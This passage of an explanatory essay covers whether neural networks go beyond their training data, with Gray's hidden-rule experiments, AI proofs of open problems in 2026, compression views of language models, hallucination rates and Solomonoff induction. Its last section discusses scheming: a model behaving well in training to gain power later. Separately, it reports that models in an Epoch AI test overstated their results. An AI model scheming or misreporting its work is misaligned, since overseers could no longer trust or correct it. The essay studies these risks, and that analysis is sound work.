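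Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by leaving every position where that pattern occurred out of the loss. Suppose the hidden pattern is 101. It has two ones, so the right answer is 0, but the network never gets to see that answer. The other seven patterns look like this:

| Bits that differ from 101 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
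| 1 | 001, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 010 | 1 |

Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so the three closest patterns all have the wrong answer. Let each known pattern vote for its own value, with a weight w that depends on its distance. The total in favour of the right answer is

−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3)

Closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones, so w(1) is at least as large as w(2). The total therefore can't be positive, and the vote is either wrong or tied. Gray proves similar results for Gaussian-kernel methods and decision trees. They all get the hidden entry wrong, whichever one it is.

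Being outside the convex hull does not cause this difficulty. The eight patterns are the corners of a cube, and each corner lies outside the hull of the other seven. If the rule were "follow the majority" and the hidden pattern were 000, it would be just as far outside the hull, but its three nearest neighbours would all have the same answer as it does.

Although no training example states the hidden answer, it does have consequences that the network can detect:

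1. The network predicts the next row. Nothing in the loss scores its guess at a cell where the pattern was 101.
2. The predicted row becomes the input for the next prediction, and so on for four steps.
3. A wrong guess enters three neighbourhoods in the following step. Under XOR, one wrong bit flips the result in each of them, unless another error cancels it.
4. Most of those results are at positions that the loss does score. The gradient runs back through the chain and changes the original guess.

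Gray used an equation solver to check that the examples contained enough information to determine the hidden outputs. One step reveals nothing about them. Two steps give about 31 equations for the 12.5 unknown cells in an average row, which is enough to determine them all. So the network goes beyond the examples it has seen, but only to results they imply, like a mathematician who derives a theorem from axioms.

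### How often the networks succeeded

Gray trained ten two-layer Transformers for each condition (ten per hidden pattern in the XOR experiments), each from a different random starting point. In "soft" training, the network's predicted probabilities became the input for the next step, so the gradient could flow through the whole chain. In "hard" training, the program first rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1 and used an approximate gradient. Rule D is more complicated and depends on five cells, which have 32 possible patterns.

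| Rule | Hidden patterns | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Each of the 8 in turn | Soft, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| XOR | The 6 that had always failed, in turn | Soft, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 at once | Soft, 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 16 of 32 at once | Soft, 50 passes | 0 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 at once | Hard | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 at once | One step only | 0 of 10 |

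The 47 successes were unevenly spread across the six patterns. Four patterns succeeded in every run, and the other two succeeded in three and four runs out of ten. The total also leaves out two other patterns, which Gray didn't train for longer and which had each succeeded in four of ten short runs.

The bottom two rows suggest that the network learns the missing entries from later steps. With only one step, its average accuracy on the hidden patterns of Rule D was 63.1%, about what it would get by always giving their most common answer. But predicting from similar patterns isn't guaranteed to fail for Rule D, as it is for XOR. The closest check is an experiment with a different three-cell rule, where hard training recovered hidden entries in 10 of 60 runs even though a vote of the three nearest patterns gave the wrong answer. So the network can recover hidden entries without soft training,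 but it does so much less often.

The XOR networks at first behaved as the similarity picture predicts. Their accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until they got about 85% of the visible cells right. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy near zero means being consistently wrong. In successful runs, accuracy on the hidden pattern then rose sharply. Gray examined two networks that reached 100% and found that their outputs depended on combinations of the three bits in the way XOR requires.

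A second experiment is closer to how language models learn. The network received five numbers and had to identify the two operations that connected them, apply them and write out the steps. The seven possible operations made 49 ordered pairs, one of which never appeared in training. Averaged over all 49 choices of missing pair, the network got 41.8% of the held-out problems right, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method. However, a simple program that learned a table for each operation and tried every pair scored nearly 100% on the pairs for which Gray gives figures. This network also did much worse when it couldn't write out intermediate results, with accuracy on one pair falling from 73% to 29%.

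Gray is right that these results refute one strong claim, that the Transformer design makes it impossible to learn a rule entry that never appears in the training data. But they don't show how often large language models learn such entries, because the networks were tiny, the data had no noise, and developers don't normally train language models by feeding whole rows of probabilities back in.

### New mathematics in 2026

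Unsolved mathematical problems are a better test for large models, because the proofs can't be in the training text and people can check them, sometimes by computer.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. It's also not just a matter of searching through odd cases until one breaks a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

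Two of the proofs came within a few days of each other in November. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day, after the communities ran several independent checking programs and confirmed that the code proves the right statement.

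The other result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities that can be computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. They add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Determinants are easy to compute. The proof establishes that permanents aren't, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications has to grow faster than any power of the grid's size n. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. (Ω here hides a constant factor.)

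A day later, OpenAI's model contradicted many experts on how few steps are needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps, and people had been trying to lower the exponent since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. The model proved that it is exactly 9/4. A system that could only repeat the most common opinion in its training text would presumably have favoured 2.

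Experts in the fields do recognize old ideas in some of this work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and his own paper, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", but he still called the solutions "deeply creative".

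*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives examples both for and against the idea that a network can go beyond its training data. One of OpenAI's proofs, by its own description, makes two existing methods compatible. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's proof doesn't need such a definition.

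Most human proofs also recombine known steps, so the claim that models can't produce anything new is false in any sense that would let us predict what they can't do.

### What models still do badly

OpenAI's successes came alongside many failures. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9%. Some of those results were only partial solutions.

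Models have been less successful at inventing things outside mathematics. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a method for training AI models that matched a recent human method they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that had been exposed to the method before the test did better but didn't fully solve the task either.

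The models did better once the answer was in their training data, which fits the interpolation view. But those models were also newer, so we can't tell how much the knowledge helped. The test also covered only one invention. It is good evidence that the models tested weren't reliable at inventing training methods, but weak evidence about why.

Inputs longer than those in training are an older difficulty. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 500. One task was parity, the function Gray used, but computed over the whole sequence. Transformers did little better than guessing, while some older designs that read one symbol at a time got perfect scores. Anil and colleagues found in the same year that making Transformers larger didn't fix such failures, although prompting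 language models to write out intermediate steps helped a lot.

Gray attributes these failures to how Transformers represent positions, not to a general inability to compute. This is at least part of the explanation. In Gray's XOR experiment, the network learned a separate list of numbers for each of the 101 positions in the row. A 102nd cell would have no trained list, so the network couldn't be relied on to apply the rule there. The network therefore learned XOR only for rows of one width, which is less than a person means by knowing the rule.

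### The network and the search around it

Perhaps the network only interpolates, and the new results come from the system around it. A modern system can write out long chains of reasoning, abandon approaches that fail, try again and pass the result to a proof checker.

ARC-AGI raised this question in 2024. Early language models had scored close to zero on the puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's spending limit and 88% with about 172 times as much computing. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning. On that view, Chollet could have been right about networks on their own and people could still be wrong to expect the same limits from systems built on them. (Chollet and colleagues published a harder version of the test in 2025.)

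We can work out roughly what search contributes. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of success and five thousand give 99%. So a system that nearly always fails on a single attempt can nearly always succeed with search and checking. But a checker can only reject bad proofs, and something still has to write the good one. If a program picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing a particular proof of 1,000 tokens would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and no amount of checking would help. The network raises p from almost zero to a level where search is feasible.

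OpenAI attributes almost all of the October results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is enough for a lot of trial and error within one attempt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

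For most questions about danger it doesn't matter much how the credit divides, because people will use the whole system.

### Interpolation in an unspecified latent space

A defender can grant all this and reply that the network interpolates in its latent space, meaning among its internal representations instead of its raw inputs. Without further detail, that is true of anything that computes a function, including a pocket calculator. For any function f, we can represent each input x by the single number f(x). Inputs with the same answer then have the same representation, so copying the nearest neighbour's answer works perfectly. For XOR, the representation is the parity of the three bits, which is 1 for all the odd patterns and 0 for all the even ones. The hidden pattern therefore has the same representation as the other patterns that share its answer.

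But building that representation requires computing XOR, and Gray's measurements show where the network does this. Before the Transformer layers, at any fixed position in the row, flipping a bit always moves a pattern's embedding by the same distance. Training can stretch or rotate the cube of eight patterns but can't bend it, so similarity still doesn't predict the hidden answer. After the layers, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) could predict it with 94 to 100% accuracy. The random forest was interpolating, but it could do so only because the network had already computed XOR.

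The latent-space claim becomes testable if its defender says in advance which layer they mean, how they measure distance, and which new problems should therefore be too far away to solve. Balestriero and colleagues did something like this for the convex hull when they measured embeddings from a particular network and found that most lay outside the hull. If someone chooses the space only after seeing which problems the network solved, no result can count against the claim.

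### What the claim did to risk estimates

Some dangers require a system to come up with something that isn't in its training text, such as a new way to attack computers or a faster way to build better AI. The risk from any one of these is roughly

P(harm) = P(the system can do it) × P(harm, given that it can)

Someone who believes that networks can only interpolate will set the first factor close to zero. The second factor, and any evidence about the system's aims, will then hardly matter. Because the belief sounds like a theorem, people are also less likely to update when models improve. Gray describes the same step in arguments that AI progress must level off. According to these arguments, models only recombine patterns they have seen, so those patterns limit what they can do, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning can change that.

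Forecasts made this way would have done badly. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. Anyone who thought those failures showed a permanent limit would have considered it extremely unlikely that models would do the mathematics they did in autumn 2026.

A network can go beyond its training data and still follow the wrong rule. In Gray's XOR experiment, some of the networks that failed on two of the hidden patterns had found a different but consistent rule. Their good accuracy on the visible patterns did not reveal this. Similarly, a model trained on examples of good behaviour that leave some situations out might act competently in those situations but not do what its developers wanted. The interpolation picture is falsely reassuring about such failures because it suggests that a network breaks down outside its training data,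 like the line that gives 34 degrees at midnight, and that its mistakes there should be obvious and incompetent.

None of this justifies setting the first factor close to one for every task. Systems have done best so far where they can easily check an attempt, as with a formal proof, and Epoch AI's models did poorly where each attempt meant running an experiment. An estimate of what a system can invent should therefore depend on the task, including how quickly the system can tell that an idea doesn't work. An attacker usually knows within seconds whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so the mathematical results are probably a better guide to the risk of break-ins than the failed attempts to invent a training method.

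## Compression: is a language model a lossy copy of its text?

People who think that language models interpolate also tend to think of them as compressed files, because software often restores a missing pixel in a compressed photo by averaging the pixels around it. In this comparison, a model is a smaller copy of its training text, and its mistakes come from the compression. A theorem supports part of this view, but it applies to exact copies, and most people who make the comparison have inexact copies in mind.

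### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

Morse code generally gives common letters shorter codes. E, the most common letter in English, is a single dot, while Q has four signals. The best possible code follows the same principle and uses about −log₂ p bits for anything with probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 needs 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 needs 10.

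Suppose a model reads "Paris is in France" one token at a time and gives the tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1/64 | 6 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| in | 1/8 | 3 |
| France | 1/2 | 1 |

Encoding the sentence with the model takes 12 bits, an average of 3 bits per token. Without a model, each token in a 100,000-token vocabulary would need a 17-bit number, so the sentence would take 68 bits. The average number of bits per token is the same quantity as the training loss in a different unit. The loss formula uses natural logarithms, so it gives 2.08 instead of 3. Whenever training lowers the loss on some text, it shortens the code for that text.

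Most tokens don't cost a whole number of bits, so giving each token its own string of digits would waste space. Arithmetic coding avoids this by turning the whole text into one number:

1. Take the line from 0 to 1 and divide it into segments, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. Keep the segment for "Paris", which has a width of 1/64.
2. Divide that segment in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second token. The part for "is" has a width of 1/256.
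3. Carry on to the end of the text. After "France" the width is 1/4,096, the product of all four probabilities.
4. Write down a binary fraction that picks out this last segment. Since 1/4,096 is 2⁻¹², 13 binary digits are enough.
5. A receiver with the same model divides the line in the same way, sees which segments contain the number, and reads off the tokens in order.

With exact arithmetic, the code is never more than two bits longer than the ideal, however long the text. Conversely, a compression program can be turned into a predictor by trying each possible next symbol and giving the highest probability to the one that lengthens the compressed file least. In this sense, even gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, is a language model, though a poor one.

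### A text model that compresses speech

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used Chinchilla 70B with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B is a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives each compressed size as a percentage of the original.

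| Method | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

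(The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla's training data consisted of text, so a stored copy of that text could hardly help it compress speech. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that some sounds or images were included as text. They attribute the compression to the model picking up patterns in each 2,048-byte sample as it reads, and its compression does generally improve further into a sample. The small Transformer couldn't do this, and more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech.

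As the last row shows, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a receiver can't decode anything without them. Delétang and colleagues estimate that, counting its weights, a model of this kind saves space overall only when it compresses terabytes of data or more. In principle, the sender could transmit the short program that trains the model instead of the weights, and the receiver could repeat the training while decoding, but this would take a huge amount of computing.

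The same accounting applies to a model's own training text. The earlier example had 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, the text fills 60 terabytes. If the model compresses it to a tenth of its size, the encoded text takes 6 terabytes and the weights take 16 gigabytes. Anyone with both could recover the text exactly. But developers release only the weights, which would be less than 0.3% of the compressed file. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the weights contain a copy of the text, either exact or lossy.

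The theorem also doesn't establish how well a model writes, because code length measures only how well the model predicts existing text. Delétang and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate when a model generates text, so good compression doesn't guarantee good samples.

### The photocopier and the orange juice

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang begins with a real photocopier fault. In 2013, a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. The machine had saved memory by storing only one version of areas that looked alike. The wrong numbers were sharp, so nobody could spot them without the original.

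Chiang asks readers to imagine saving the whole web on a server with only 1% of the space it needs. The server would have to keep statistical regularities and discard the exact words, so it could return the gist of a page but never a quotation. ("Never" was too strong, as Llama 3.1 70B's recall of *Harry Potter* shows.) The essay makes three claims that we can test:

- Made-up answers, or hallucinations, are a result of compression. A system that has discarded 99% of its text should be expected to invent a good deal of what it writes.
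- GPT-3, a 2020 model, had not worked out the principles of arithmetic from its examples and had only a superficial approximation of them.
- Training a model on the output of earlier models is like photocopying a photocopy. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data.

Chiang also said the analogy would stop applying once models produced output as good as their input. People who use metaphors rarely specify when they would give them up.

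A week later, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) proposed a different kind of compression. It treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. A model removes the randomness and keeps the structure, like a factory that removes the water from orange juice, and it adds new randomness when it generates text. Under both comparisons, we should expect a model to invent birthdays, because they are arbitrary details. Arithmetic is all structure, so a model should retain it if it works like the concentrate, but could easily get it wrong if it works like the JPEG.

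### Why some models guess far more than others

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models make up answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of factual questions on 42 topics, and the version from autumn 2026 has 3,000 questions. A model can answer or say that it doesn't know. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that it failed to get right:

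hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The figures below for Google's models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and those for OpenAI's models come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
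| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |

All language models start by learning to predict text, and none can store everything in its training data. If the pressure to compress determined how often they make things up, we'd expect similar rates across models, but the rates range from 4% to 59%. Compression helps explain why some facts are missing from a model, but something else seems to determine whether the model makes up an answer when a fact is missing.

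Carbon had the best net score, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with its hallucination rate of 11%, this implies that Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and only 5% wrong, so it didn't get its low rate by refusing to answer almost everything, as a model could. Astra was second in accuracy among all the models tested, so it guesses often even though it knows a lot.

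The comparison with a JPEG also leaves out that a language model computes a probability for every possible token, whereas the photocopier had no record of which labels were uncertain. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible dates for a battle. If it prints one at random, the date will be wrong at least 95% of the time and look as definite as any other. But the spread is a sign that the model hasn't learned the date, and further training could teach it to say so.

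Whether it learns to do this depends on how the training scores answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − c(1 − p)

Guessing always raises a model's expected score when wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), but when c = 1 it does so only if the model's guesses are right more than half the time. Post-training with different penalties should therefore produce models that guess at different rates, even if they store the same facts.

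Some other results fit the idea that abstaining is a trained habit. Artificial Analysis (2026) earlier found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a snapshot from September, the lowest rate of all was 1%, from a model with only a billion parameters. A model that small has very little room for facts, but this evidently didn't force it to guess. (Both results come from an older set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.)

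The evidence is still indirect. "High" was the top setting available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but it may not involve as much reasoning as OpenAI's "max", and extra reasoning might itself change how often a model guesses. The models also differ in their pre-training data. A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Still, differences in reasoning effort would have to have a very large effect to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

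Chiang wasn't sure whether a model could lose the harmful kind of blur while keeping the harmless kind, which is rewording. Argon's 4% suggests that it mostly can for factual questions.

### Arithmetic, and how little the loss reveals

Chiang's description of GPT-3 was accurate. The model nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but got five-digit sums right only about 10% of the time, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. However, Chiang also points out that the best way to compress a million worked sums is to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator. The small networks that learned modular addition did end up with something like a calculator. So the compression metaphor can explain both a model that fails at arithmetic and one that masters it.

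Models can now solve problems far harder than the sums they once got wrong by failing to carry the 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and arithmetic improved abruptly as the models got larger. On the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared two of these models to argue that the loss captures only a small part of what a model can do.

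| GPT-3 version | Loss | Typical probability of the right next token | Three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 1.97 | 14% | 9.2% correct |
| 175 billion parameters | 1.73 | 17.7% | 94.2% correct |

As a compressor, the larger model is only 12% better. At subtraction, it is the difference between nearly always failing and nearly always succeeding.

This is possible because the loss is an average over all text, and subtraction is rare. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit subtraction, and learning to subtract lowers the loss on that token by 10 bits. The average falls by only 0.00001 bits per token, while the whole difference between the two models is about 0.35 bits. Part of the jump comes from the scoring. A model that gets each of three digits right 45% of the time gets the whole answer right about 9% of the time, and one that gets each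 digit right 98% of the time gets the whole answer right about 94% of the time. The skill may have improved more steadily than the test results did.

Someone who expects a slightly better compressor to be only slightly more capable could therefore miss a dangerous new skill. Developers have to test for the skill to find out whether a model has it.

### Forgetting as part of learning

If compression is mainly damage, as in a bad photocopy, a model that discards less should be better. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, argue that discarding the right things is how language models learn. They use a theory called the information bottleneck, in which a network should minimize

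I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

X is the text so far, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the network's internal numbers. I(X; Z) measures how much information Z contains about X, and β sets the weight given to information about Y. The ideal network keeps whatever helps predict Y and discards the rest of X. So Conklin and colleagues are studying how a network compresses its current input, while Chiang was writing about how it compresses its training text.

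The theory predicts two phases of training, and both appeared in OLMo2 7B, an open model. Its internal representations first gained information, then slowly lost what wasn't useful for prediction. Smaller models had trouble with the second phase. Across six model families, models closer to the theory's ideal also tended to do better on six benchmarks.

Earlier research gives some reason for caution, since Saxe and colleagues found that the choice of activation function could produce the compression phase, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalize without it. Conklin and colleagues also had to approximate the context with short runs of tokens, because most longer passages occur only once. Their correlations show that good models tend to compress efficiently, but showing that compression makes them good would require an experiment that changes the compression and keeps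 the rest of training the same.

### Does training on model output rule out self-improvement?

The photocopy comparison fits the procedure of training each model only on text generated by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand texts that a model generates, and its successor trains only on a thousand of those texts. The chance that the fact is missing from all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the fact never appears in the successor's output, no later generation can recover it. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse.

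Mixing in outside data shrinks the original error in a simple model from *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026). If each generation gives outside data a weight α, a fraction (1 − α)ᵗ of that error remains after t generations. With α = 0.1, about 12% remains after 20 generations.

Checking a model's output can also add outside information. Barak's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which began by predicting human moves and then surpassed people by playing against itself. Its later training data was entirely its own output, but the rules of the game determined who won. Reward training works similarly for language models when a program checks their answers. So by Chiang's own criterion, his analogy no longer applies where a reliable check can pick out the good outputs.

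Zenil and colleagues conclude that AI self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis". The mathematical part of their argument is sound. A model that learns to match its predecessor's output perfectly will be a copy of its predecessor, and random deviations don't count as improvement unless something selects the better ones.

Getting from there to "not near" requires the further premise that developers will rely on imitation alone. Zenil and colleagues define symbolic model synthesis as building and testing explicit things such as programs or equations, and they allow that a neural network could do it. They count Fable and Astra, the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, as partly doing so already. How soon AI systems could improve themselves therefore depends on how well they propose and test changes, and we can't learn that from any theorem about the loss.

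### Short programs and universal induction

Others have drawn more optimistic conclusions from compression. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher and one of Delétang's co-authors, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, because he thinks better compression will help bring about human-level AI. The equivalence of prediction and compression can't establish this alone, since it also holds for gzip. Hutter also has to assume that the best compression requires understanding, and he bases his view on the theory of Solomonoff induction.

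This is a method that predicts with every possible program at once and trusts short programs more. If program q is ℓ(q) bits long and assigns probability q(x) to the data x, the combined prediction is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives, for every program q,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If a 1,000-bit program predicts some data well, Solomonoff induction needs at most 1,000 bits more than that program to encode all the data, even if there are trillions of tokens. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish.

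In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that some version of universal induction is needed to explain why AI models generalize. Their example is a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Suppose we know that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and want to predict what 0 gives. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these three facts, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. The data alone therefore doesn't favour 0, the answer most people guess, over any other. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help either, because any pattern in those could also continue in every possible way. A learner therefore has to start with an inductive bias.

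That much follows from counting, but it doesn't follow that the bias must be towards short programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, and a suitable choice of language can favour almost any prediction about a limited amount of data. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to everything the learner already has, so that "the text of *Hamlet*" is a short description for someone who owns the play. They prove that another method can beat theirs only to the extent that it has extra information about the data built in. For anyone who accepts that way of measuring length, this is a strong reason to use their method as an ideal standard. The claim that today's leading AI systems roughly approximate it is empirical, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. Predicting a system's goals from a preference for short programs would take still more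 premises.

Zenil and colleagues found a poor match in smaller models. They tested 26 versions of open models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences produced by simple programs. They compared each model with a basic method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this method a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

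Over 256 digits, however, the three best models levelled off 7 to 13 bits behind the elementary method, as a mixture would if it gave that method a smaller weight. The others kept falling further behind. So most of these models clearly don't behave like Solomonoff induction on strings of digits, though a few might, very roughly. Neither size nor post-training clearly brought the models closer to it, but the test didn't include the much larger systems that Ebtekar and colleagues have in mind.

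## Counting arguments: does the number or length of programs make hidden goals likely?

Arguments that predict a system's goals from the number or length of possible programs are most often about scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it has some other goal and expects good behaviour to win it power later. In training it acts just like a model that really wants what its developers want, so people have tried to work out which is more likely by asking how many of each there could be. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we'll probably get an X.

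### Many goals, and short ones

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compares three people who follow the Bible perfectly. Christ does it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther does it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal, who represents schemers, does it because he fears punishment, and his own goals could be anything. There is only one way to be Christ and a few ways to be Luther, who could rely on any of several equivalent Bibles, but there are countless ways to be Pascal.

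Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a more literal version. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that shares their aim has to value gold coins, but a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that it cares about the distant future and that collecting coins now is a good way to gain power later.

Hubinger also makes a separate claim about length. He treats a model as a program with three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Every model that does well on hard tasks needs much the same knowledge and planning, so the programs differ in length mainly because of the objective. An aligned model's program has to describe what the developers want, which takes longer the more complicated their wishes are. A schemer's program only has to describe the simplest possible long-term goal. The schemer's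 program could be shorter even if only one schemer were possible, and schemers could be more numerous even if each of their goals took longer to describe.

Carlsmith thinks the count alone is not enough, because training may favour one kind of model over another. Bob may likewise eat Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith relies instead on what he calls a hazy version of the argument, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because many goals could lead to it and there is no strong reason to rule it out. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that are goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, trained by standard methods and aware of their own situation. The claim about program length adds little to this estimate.

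### The same count predicts that networks learn nothing

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that an identical argument would show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no function of ten bits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and the training data gives the right answer for 100 of them. A function that fits those 100 rows can say either yes or no on each of the other 924, so the number of functions that fit is

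2⁹²⁴

That number has 279 digits. On any unseen row, half of these functions output yes and half output no, so their average accuracy there is 50%, whatever the right answers are. Fewer than one in a billion get more than 60% of the unseen rows right. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits, the network would almost certainly be useless on new inputs.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its training data contained 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Far more functions fit those 992 sums than fit the data in the ten-bit case, and nearly all of them are wrong on almost every other pair. Such networks nevertheless generalize to new sums.

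Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the bad networks usually lay close by in the space of possible weights.

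Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Elsewhere its answers depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a probability of 50%.

They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument can't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They have other reasons but only sketch them. One is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to turn on its developers in response to subtle cues.

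### Counting weights instead of functions

Training selects a function indirectly, by adjusting the weights that determine it. Researchers call the relation between weights and functions the parameter–function map. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

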